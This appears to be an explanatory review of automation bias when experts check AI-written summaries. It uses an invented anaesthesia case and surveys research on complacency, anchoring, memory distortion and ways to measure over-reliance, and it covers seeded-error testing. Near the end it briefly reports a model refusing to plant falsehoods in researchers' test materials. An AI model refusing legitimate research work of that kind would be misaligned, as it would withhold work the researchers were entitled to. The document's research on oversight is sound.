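# Automation bias in expert review of AI summaries, and what citations do about it

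## What it means to review an AI summary, and what can go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information, including one's own judgement. Researchers studied it under that name in the 1990s, in pilots working with cockpit computers. It now matters to doctors, caseworkers, lawyers and journal referees, who increasingly judge cases using AI-written summaries and are expected to catch the errors in them. British officials, for instance, have tried using such summaries to assess asylum claims.

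Take an invented case. An anaesthetist has to decide whether a 71-year-old man is fit for a hip replacement, and to sign a form recording that decision and her plan for the anaesthetic. His file runs to 340 pages of GP notes, clinic letters, blood results and scanned charts from old operations. On top lies a single page that a language model, a program that generates text, produced from the file. She has perhaps fifteen minutes, and she does not know the following:

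- One sentence on the page is false. According to the summary the patient stopped apixaban, a blood thinner, in March. In fact his cardiologist only halved the dose. If she gives him a spinal injection on that basis, he could bleed around the spinal cord.
- Another sentence, about a penicillin allergy, is true, although the patient wrote "none" under allergies on his admission form.
- Nothing on the page mentions a chart from 2011, on page 212 of the file, where a colleague noted three failed attempts to place a breathing tube.

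A reviewer is a person with relevant expertise who must approve, correct or decide on something after reading AI output about it. Many experiments on automation bias use students or paid online workers who lack such expertise. They are called participants or raters here, and findings about them may not apply to reviewers.

A summary is harder to check than advice on a single question. If she asked a program whether one shadow on an X-ray was a fracture, she could compare its answer with the picture. A summary makes dozens of claims and leaves out almost everything in the 340 pages. Nothing prompts her to question what is missing, so every line on the page could be true and the page as a whole could still give her a false idea of how risky this man's airway is. She also had no view of the patient before she read the summary, so she has no opinion of her own to compare it with. The obvious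 remedy is to read the whole file, but then the summary would no longer spare her that reading.

### Names for the failures

The anaesthetist makes a *commission error* if she accepts the false apixaban sentence because it is in the summary, and an *omission error* if she never learns of the 2011 chart because the summary does not mention it. In both cases, the summary must have caused the error. A tired anaesthetist might also have missed page 212 without any AI, so researchers have to compare people who had the aid with people who did not.

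*Automation bias* shows when the summary conflicts with another source. For example, a reviewer may remember the patient saying yesterday that he still takes "the heart tablets", but trust the summary over her own memory. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, usually because it has been right so far. After forty summaries without a mistake, she may stop opening the files of hip patients. The habit lasts partly because it does no harm on most days. The two problems overlap in practice, since someone who has stopped checking rarely sees information that contradicts the summary. A 2019 article for clinicians, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describes complacent users as least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. A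 summariser that seldom errs may therefore leave her less likely to catch the errors it does make.

*Trust* is the anaesthetist's belief about how dependable the AI is, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is what she does with the output, accepting it or overriding it. Lee and See (2004) distinguished the two in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research across several disciplines, treating trust as an attitude that guides behaviour without fully determining it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, the anaesthetist might rate the summariser poorly on a questionnaire and still rely on it when she signs, because she cannot read 340 pages in fifteen minutes. Lee and See also asked how closely trust follows a system's real capability, which they called calibration, and whether people trust particular functions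 separately. If the software is good at allergies and bad at changes of dose, one overall level of trust will suit neither.

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on whether the output is right:

| | The statement is right | The statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts it** | Appropriate reliance: she avoids penicillin | Over-reliance: she plans the spinal injection as if he had stopped apixaban |
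| **She overrides it** | Under-reliance: she believes the admission form and orders a penicillin | Appropriate reliance: she reads the March letter and treats him as still on apixaban |

The 2011 chart has no cell in this table because the summary contains no statement about it for her to accept or override. A study that scores reliance statement by statement will miss omission errors.

"Over-reliance" also suggests that the reviewer was lazy or credulous. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) objected to the term for this reason. They argued that it may reflect misunderstandings of why people err with computer support, and that it steers organisations towards training and new procedures that don't address some of the causes. The objection is fair, and the term is safest when used only to describe an outcome. In this sense, a reviewer who studied the March letter carefully but misread it has over-relied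 on the summary, as has one who never opened the letter. The causes are still debated. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses both a "cognitive heuristic" account, in which the bias is a mental shortcut, and an "overtrust" account.

### From control rooms to prescribing

The difficulty predates AI-written text. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from flight decks. Engineers there automated whatever they could and left the human operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed. She argued that monitoring was close to hopeless, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The classic way to enforce attention was to make operators keep a log, but people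 can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also had to judge the work of a computer that was installed because it could do the job better than they could. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task", because when a computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

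Not all of this carries over to the anaesthetist. The file doesn't change while she reads, and she could in principle check any line of the summary against it. But her signature can become like the operator's log. Bainbridge also noticed that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, and that someone who takes over from an automatic system lacks that feel. A reviewer who starts from the summary lacks it too. Bainbridge saw that automatic systems can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and wanted them to "fail obviously". Errors in a summary are not obvious, because a wrong date in a fluent sentence looks exactly like a right one.

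In experiments in the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, whose instruments are computer displays, fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. They called the errors "automation bias" when they came from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot relied on the computer's prompt instead of looking.

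The clearest comparison from this programme is in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on work done with Mosier. In a simulated flight task, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

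The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the same screen showed the contrary reading. The aid was still worth having, which is easy to forget in discussions of automation bias, because the aided students did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for the unaided group.

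In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described three ways in which people handle automation badly. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often because its alarms have gone off falsely too many times. *Abuse* occurs when designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever was not automated. A hospital would fit this last description if it brought in summaries to shorten pre-operative assessment and kept the signature on the form, but never asked what the signer could still check. The anaesthetist's mistake would then begin with how the hospital introduced the summaries, before she reviewed one.

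Medical researchers took up these ideas as computers began to advise clinicians. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree nine simulated cases, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. In every case, one medicine was clearly dangerous for the patient. Some cases came with correct alerts and some with none. In the rest, the software flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one.

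| Share of cases in which students... | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Neither interruptions nor longer, more complex cases made a significant difference. The 8.3% under correct alerts is under-reliance, because those students saw a valid warning and overrode it. The more important result for judging AI summaries is that these near-graduates missed 49.1% of the dangerous prescriptions without any help. An aided reviewer should therefore be compared with an unaided one, who is far from perfect. Wrong advice still made the students do much worse than they did unaided, even though they had been told beforehand that the alerts were sometimes incorrect and that they should "always double check" against a built-in drug reference.

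*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, an article of May 2026, still divides the risk to clinical judgement into commission and omission errors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) place automation bias among the risks to human autonomy in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research synthesis written with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They define the bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Its size and persistence, they note, appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they held more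 favourable attitudes towards AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Their definition fits the apixaban sentence well but the 2011 chart less well, because a reviewer who never sees page 212 has no contradictory information to discount.

### What "trust but verify" demands

The usual advice to someone in the anaesthetist's position is to trust but verify. That protects the patient only if she can check the summary, does check it, and checks it in a way that would reveal an error.

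To check the summary, the reviewer needs access to the file, enough time, enough knowledge to recognise a mistake, and a way to find the right page among 340. A *citation* helps with the last of these. It points from a statement in the summary to a document or passage said to support it. A link from the apixaban sentence to the cardiologist's letter would narrow her search from the whole file to a single page.

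People who can check an aid's output often don't, or don't check it well enough. Skitka's students had the correct gauges in view the whole time, and the medical students could open the drug reference from the alert itself. In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some of them that they *must* verify the aid's instructions, and for half, the word "Verify" appeared beside each instruction. Neither measure reduced errors. Teaching students about commission and omission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not change omission errors.

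Looking at the source is not always enough either. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people viewed all the information they needed and still followed the wrong recommendation, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". The anaesthetist might open the March letter, see the word apixaban and the right month, and close it. She would have confirmed that the letter exists and is on the right subject, but she needed to check for *support*, which means that the cited passage, read on its own terms, establishes the statement. The letter does not support the statement that the patient stopped the drug, because it only halves the dose.

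She could follow every citation in the summary, find that each passage supported its sentence, and still never see the 2011 chart on page 212. To find it, she would have to start from something other than the summary, such as her own list of what she wants to know about any patient, with previous anaesthetics near the top.

Citations directly affect only whether the reviewer *can* check a summary, and only for the statements it contains. They might also lead her to check more often, because checking takes less effort, or less often, because a page full of links looks as if somebody has already checked it.

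## Why reviewers stop checking

A link to the cardiologist's letter might make the anaesthetist check the apixaban sentence, depending on why she would otherwise skip it. Some causes keep a reviewer from opening the file. Others are harder to notice, because the reviewer opens the file and looks at the right page but still misses the error.

### Divided attention

People have limited attention and tend to focus it where something seems likely to go wrong, so a system that has worked all morning can seem less in need of checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

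In the standard demonstration, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled a third task and sometimes failed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about twenty minutes, those with the constant system were much worse at noticing its failures. When the researchers took away the manual tasks, participants caught the failures efficiently with either system.

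On this account, complacency is more like triage than laziness. The participants could not watch everything, so it made sense to neglect the task a machine was already doing. An anaesthetist with a ringing phone and two more patients to see before lunch makes a similar choice when she accepts the summary without checking it.

A less reliable system would not solve the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire on complacency, cites an experiment in which people noticed more failures when the automation failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. The paper also reports complacency in both experts and novices.

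Competing work does not explain everything, either. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias even in people who had only one task. It typically appeared when they were making a diagnosis and when the aid's answer was hard to verify. Verification complexity is the mental work of establishing whether an automated answer is right. The medical students in the prescribing experiment fit this pattern, since interruptions made no significant difference to their errors. A quiet room would therefore help the anaesthetist less than the early flight simulations suggest, because she would still have to compare 340 pages with a single page.

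### Rare errors

People are also more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare, even when no machine is involved. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

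Experts at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, and they missed 12%. People also become worse at picking out infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they work, according to several studies cited in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of how operators lose track of automated systems.

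Checking a sentence against a letter differs from searching a picture, so the size of the effect may not carry over, though the direction probably does. If one statement in fifty is false, a reviewer who checks ten will usually find no errors, and she then has less reason to read the eleventh passage closely. For the same reason, an experiment that puts an error in every second summary would probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work.

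### The AI's answer as an anchor

Even a reviewer who looks closely may end up near the AI's answer because she saw it first. Psychologists call this anchoring. The first information people see pulls their later judgements towards it, even when it shouldn't.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI's estimates influenced 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then estimated the same images again two weeks later with the AI's figure on the screen. In each round, they did half the images under a ten-second countdown. The AI, a working detection model, was accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

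The researchers then fitted a statistical model that treated the final estimate as a weighted sum:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

If the AI's figure was 20 points higher, the final estimate was about 9 points higher. Under the countdown, the two weights were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

A weight of 0.44 can be reasonable. Averaging two independent estimates often beats either one, and Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is rational for well-meant, independent advice. The AI reduced the typical error from 13.55 to 11.74 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.29 to 12.23 with it. But the staff also moved towards the AI's figure when it was poor, though less far.

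The results look different when measured by decisions instead of averages. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so moving an estimate across that threshold can change what happens to the patient. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the staff moved across the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38 (about 7% of all assisted estimates). Earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. Since nobody repeated the task without the AI, ordinary inconsistency between a person's two attempts at a difficult estimate may explain some of the 38.

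More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Confidence was a poor guide, because staff felt more confident in their answers with the AI than without it, and the more confident they were in an assisted answer, the more they tended to have relied on the AI for it.

These pathologists had at least judged every image for themselves two weeks earlier. The anaesthetist starts from the summary, so she has nothing to put in place of the 0.55. Scepticism may not protect her either. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who had both AI summaries and user reviews. They mostly said they preferred the reviews, so a warning to distrust AI would have told them something they already believed. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them that way.

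### Memory of the original

Some reviewers know the case first-hand. A doctor may read an AI summary of a consultation she held, or a caseworker may read one of an interview he conducted last week. Reading the summary can alter their memory of the event, so their memory may not be an independent check.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a short animated video in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield ("give way") sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the video and took a memory test, which included a two-choice question about the sign. Of those whose summary had the sign right, 83.6% answered correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary had it wrong. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that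 there were 331 participants, and that neither their trust in AI nor whether they believed an AI or a person had written the summary made a difference.

The participants still remembered the video overall. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 96.6% correctly said whether the scene took place by day or by night.

With two options, someone who remembered nothing would be right half the time by guessing, so 44.8% does not mean that most people had a vivid false memory of the wrong sign. Some may never have noticed the sign and taken it from the summary. The accurate summaries will also have reminded some people of the right answer, which widens the gap of nearly 39 points. These distinctions matter less for reviewing than for a theory of memory because, whatever the cause, many participants could no longer use what they had seen to correct what they had read.

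Reviewers also typically read the summary at an unfavourable time, just before they decide. According to SmarterArticles, Loftus, Miller and Burns found in 1970s experiments with 1,242 participants that misleading information did more damage when people received it just before a memory test than straight after the event.

The researchers had edited the false sign into AI-written text, whereas the models' own most striking error was an omission. When Sim, Eiger and Kohno had ChatGPT and Gemini write 20 summaries of the videos, 19 did not mention that the car hit anyone. The figures of 83.6% and 44.8% therefore apply only to a substituted detail, and do not show whether a doctor forgets a symptom because the summary of her consultation leaves it out.

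### Checks that could not have found the error

In one study of programmers, most of those who missed an error had made some effort to check, so doing too little may not be the only reason reviewers accept errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent, which wrote the code and edited the file itself. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers, so their expertise falls somewhere between that of raters and expert reviewers. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic tests that participants had to run before handing in their work. The researchers explained in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions.

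In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the defect. Testing a £10 charge followed by a £10 refund would, because the balance should be zero and the code would return £10.

The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

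| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked in some way beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total fixed to 28 of 71. The biggest drop came at an early stage. In 23 tasks, participants made a generic check, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five others, the evidence was on the screen but they did not see what it meant.

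In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was more informative than confidence, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%. They were no more likely to check than before, but they aimed and interpreted their checks better. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall catch rate reflects the choice of defects as much as the participants' performance.

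Programming knowledge helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The anaesthetist can go wrong in the same way. She might ask the summariser whether it is sure about apixaban, or open the March letter and see that it mentions the drug. Neither check would tell her whether the patient stopped taking it or the cardiologist halved his dose. To find out, she has to ask what the letter would contain if he were still on the drug, and then look for a dose.

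### When a check is worth its cost

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) proposes that over-reliance is partly a choice, whereas most of the explanations above treat missed errors as failures of perception or judgement. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they are likely to lose by relying on the AI. Five studies tested this by asking a total of 731 participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Over-reliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow, and the money at stake. An explanation could reduce over-reliance if it made the AI's answer easier to verify.

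For a single statement in a summary, one can write the idea as an inequality. A reviewer checks when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the probability she assigns to the statement being wrong, d is the chance that her check would find the error, L is the loss if she misses it, and c is the effort checking takes. The left-hand side is the average value of the check to her.

Suppose, for illustration, that the anaesthetist thinks one statement in fifty is wrong (p = 0.02) and that a check would find nine errors in ten (d = 0.9). A missed error would mean two hours of rearranged surgery for her (L = 120 minutes). The check is then worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 120 = 2.16 minutes of her time.

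| Situation | Believed p | Worth of a check | Cost of a check | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation: she searches the file | 0.02 | 2.16 min | 5 min | No |
| Citation: she opens the passage | 0.02 | 2.16 min | 0.5 min | Yes |
| Citation, which also reassures her | 0.004 | 0.43 min | 0.5 min | No |

In the second row, the citation leads her to check, as its designers hope. In the third, she believes that only one statement in 250 is wrong just because there is a link, so she stops checking again. The break-even point is p = 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 120), or about one statement in 216. If she believes errors are rarer than that, even a half-minute check is not worth making.

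Skipping the check is not always a mistake. If statements with citations are wrong only once in 250 times, the time the reviewer saves is worth the risk. If they are still wrong once in 50 times, each skipped check saves her half a minute but loses her 2.16 minutes on average. The danger is that the real error rate is higher than she believes, so it matters a great deal whether citations raise trust more than they should.

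The chance d is also easy to misjudge. In the coding study, people who did some extra checking fixed the defect in 28 of 65 tasks, or 43%, and their confidence ratings suggest they thought they were doing much better. Anchoring and altered memory would lower d further without the reviewer noticing, since both affect how she reads the evidence once she has it in front of her.

Lyell and Coiera's verification complexity belongs mainly in c, and it varies widely between statements. A reviewer can check "Apixaban stopped in March" against one letter, but checking "No previous problems with anaesthesia" requires reading every anaesthetic chart in the file, because no single cited passage can establish it. For the 2011 chart, which the summary leaves out, c is the effort of searching the whole file, and citations do not reduce it.

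The time spent checking also adds up. If the summary contains forty statements with a link each, opening every link takes twenty minutes at half a minute per link. The anaesthetist has fifteen minutes, so she would have to choose which links to open even if each check were worth making on its own.

### Where the inequality fails

With p and d as before, a five-minute search is worthwhile whenever missing an error would be worse than losing 278 minutes. Bleeding around the spinal cord is surely worse than that. A reviewer who followed the inequality and counted the patient's injury in full would check the apixaban sentence even without a link. Some reviewers would not, which suggests that the formula leaves something out.

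The formula leaves out habit. It assumes that the reviewer decides afresh whether to check each statement, but a complacent reviewer may no longer be making that decision. Her estimate of p can also become outdated. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a study in which people classified ships with an automated aid, suggests that busy operators may stop tracking the automation's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it. If a software update made the summariser worse, a reviewer in that position could keep using her estimate from before the update.

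Reviewers can also overreact to recent events. In the coding study, automatic tests sometimes flagged the agent's mistake for participants. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success is weak evidence about an agent's reliability, so it should hardly have changed anyone's p. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because only six people produced those 11 cases.

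Fatigue makes checking feel harder and makes it less likely to find anything. Measuring c in time misses this, because the link takes half a minute to open at both nine in the morning and six in the evening. Time pressure can do similar damage. Among the pathology staff, the countdown made harmful switches worse but not more frequent. When staff gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, their estimates were on average 27.79 points from the truth with the countdown and 19.42 without it.

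The last difficulty is who bears the loss L. The maze participants stood to lose their own money. The anaesthetist spends her own minutes on checking, but the patient suffers most of the harm if she misses the error. Suppose, again for illustration, that the total harm is equivalent to 3,000 minutes and that she feels 120 of them. A check is worth 54 minutes if she counts all the harm, so she should search the file, but only 2.16 minutes if she counts her own share, so she signs without searching. Few doctors are that indifferent to their patients, but a hospital that allows fifteen minutes for each file pushes them in the same direction by making the time for each check harder to spare.

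## How over-reliance is measured

A hospital might test whether AI summaries harm its anaesthetists' decisions by comparing how often they decide correctly with and without them. The two rates could be almost equal even if the anaesthetists had largely stopped catching the AI's errors, because good summaries can improve about as many decisions as bad ones spoil.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found this pattern in 35,613 judgements by 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive. Some worked alone, while others saw three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short rationale. Three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

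Overall accuracy barely changed with the candidate answers, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their effect differed between items the model got right when answering on its own and items it got wrong.

| | Raters alone | With candidate answers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | −0.8 |
| Items the model got wrong (34.7% of items) | 36.7% | 20.6% | −16.1 |
| Items the model got right (65.3% of items) | about 76% | about 84% | +7.3 |

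The overall change is the average of the other two, weighted by how common each kind of item was:

0.347 × (−16.1) + 0.653 × 7.3 = −5.6 + 4.8 = −0.8

In other words, the raters lost about 220 right answers where the model was wrong and gained about 190 where it was right.

The weights matter as much as the raters' behaviour. If the model had been right on 95% of items and the raters had reacted in the same way, the sum would be 0.05 × (−16.1) + 0.95 × 7.3, a gain of 6.1 points. The help would look successful even though raters would miss the same share of the model's errors. If raters react this way, overall accuracy rises whenever the model is right more than about 69% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore least informative about over-reliance when the model is usually right.

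A second type of assistance split each item into smaller questions, many already answered by a different model. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational because they recruited for each condition separately and their records do not establish random assignment. The raters were paid online workers, not domain experts. "Wrong" describes the answer the model gave when working alone, which was not always the advice that raters saw. On two of the eight sets of items, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% therefore only approximates how often bad advice misled people, though its direction fits an earlier Google DeepMind study of fact-checking that the project built on.

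The way researchers count ratings can also create or hide an effect. On one set of items, data left over from before the study gave the unassisted group about seven ratings per item, while the assisted groups had three. Because larger panels vote more accurately, the extra ratings reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed them. For the same reason, a panel's accuracy is not a measure of how accurate one anaesthetist is when signing alone.

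### Counting caught errors

Accuracy on the items the AI got wrong suits tasks with one answer per item. A summary makes many statements, so the more natural measure is the catch rate:

catch rate = AI errors the reviewer detects or corrects ÷ AI errors in the material

A reviewer can make the right decision without catching an error in the summary. Suppose the anaesthetist believes the false sentence about apixaban but chooses a general anaesthetic because of the patient's back trouble. Her decision may be right, but she has missed the error, and it will still be there for the next reader.

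Neither measure shows whether the AI caused the mistake. To find out, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had participants answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They counted only cases in which the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right:

relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

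relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100% for someone who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's. Subtracting relative self-reliance from 100% gives the rate of over-reliance, and subtracting relative AI reliance from 100% gives the rate of under-reliance. The measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the AI or on their own judgment.

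The 200 participants, recruited online, judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who saw only the AI's advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.6%, meaning that when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its advice about 70% of the time. Their relative self-reliance was 71.9%, meaning that when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer about 28% of the time. A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was higher, at 38.9%, and their relative self-reliance was similar, at 69.5%.

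Other studies have found similar reluctance to switch to the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets covering 1,229 people, of whom 150 were dermatologists or endoscopists and most of the rest were online participants. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong.

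Switching rates from these experiments could easily understate how far the summary leads the anaesthetist, because she reads it first. The measure assumes that a person has her own answer before the advice arrives, and committing to that answer may make her more likely to keep it. This may partly explain why the people in these experiments look stubborn rather than over-reliant.

Researchers can estimate switching without a first answer by using a comparison group that gets no advice. Berger and colleagues did this for some of their datasets:

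switching rate = (share giving the AI's answer with advice − share giving it without) ÷ share not giving it without

In the prescribing experiment, for example, medical students missed 49.1% of the dangerous medicines without alerts and 77.8% with incorrect ones, so the rate is (77.8 − 49.1) ÷ (100 − 49.1), or 56%. By this estimate, students missed more than half of the dangerous medicines they would have caught without the incorrect alerts. The estimate assumes that no student noticed a danger because of an incorrect alert. Applying the method to summaries would mean paying some reviewers to work from the whole file, which may explain why researchers prefer shorter tasks.

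### Telling errors from true statements

A reviewer could catch every error by striking out every sentence, so her catch rate has to be read alongside the number of true statements she changes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two measures. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the oversight of AI, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to checking an AI's draft. Peh and Dodgson's institute is developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI.

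Let H be the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and F the share of true statements she wrongly changes. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the reviewer tells errors from true statements, and it is zero if she is guessing. *Response bias*, written c, is defined here as positive if she tends to leave statements alone and negative if she tends to change them.

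Three invented reviewers show why both numbers are useful.

| | Errors corrected (H) | True statements changed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Reviewer B | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Reviewer C | 60% | 1% | 2.58 | 1.04 |

A and B have the same catch rate, but B reaches hers partly by changing sentences too readily, including half of the true ones. C is as good as A at telling true from false, but she catches fewer errors than either because she needs more convincing before she changes anything. A warning that the summariser makes mistakes might help C, but it would only lead B to change more true sentences.

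A citation link should raise d′ if it takes the reviewer to the right passage, because she then has better evidence, but it should raise c if it merely reassures her. The catch rate alone could not separate these effects, and it would not change if they cancelled out.

When a summary contains only a few errors, a reviewer may catch them all, which gives an H of 100% and an infinite z. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the number of errors, so catching three out of three gives 3.5 ÷ 4, or 87.5%. Estimates from a single summary are still rough, so Peh and colleagues recommend combining results from several summaries.

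Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hit. Berger and colleagues count accepting right advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Switching to this definition reverses the sign of c for the same decisions but leaves d′ unchanged. By their definition, the pooled rates of 34% for hits and 20% for false alarms give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People told right advice from wrong only a little better than chance, and tended to reject advice of either kind.

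No single value of c is best everywhere. In simplified form, the theory sets this threshold:

β = (share of statements that are true ÷ share that are false) × (cost of changing a true statement ÷ cost of missing an error)

A reviewer should change a statement when her evidence is at least β times as likely if the statement is false as if it is true. If one statement in fifty is false and a missed error is a hundred times as harmful as a needless change, β is 49 × 0.01, or 0.49, so she should be fairly quick to intervene even though errors are rare.

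### Planting the errors

Researchers can calculate all these measures only if they know which statements are wrong. In ordinary work nobody does, because an error that everyone misses is never recorded. Researchers therefore often use *seeded errors*, which they add to the material on purpose. They check a summary against its source, then change a dose, add an unsupported claim or delete an important fact. They give the altered summary to participants and count how many of the changes each one finds. Deleting facts is especially useful because researchers then know how many omissions there were to find and can calculate a rate of omission errors, which they can't do by scoring only the statements in the summary.

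Peh and colleagues use a computer program to insert errors into the model's draft. They had first tried instructing the model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, but it refused in all five attempts and sometimes revealed the plan by explaining why. Their test also includes true but surprising statements, so that candidates who distrust everything lose marks.

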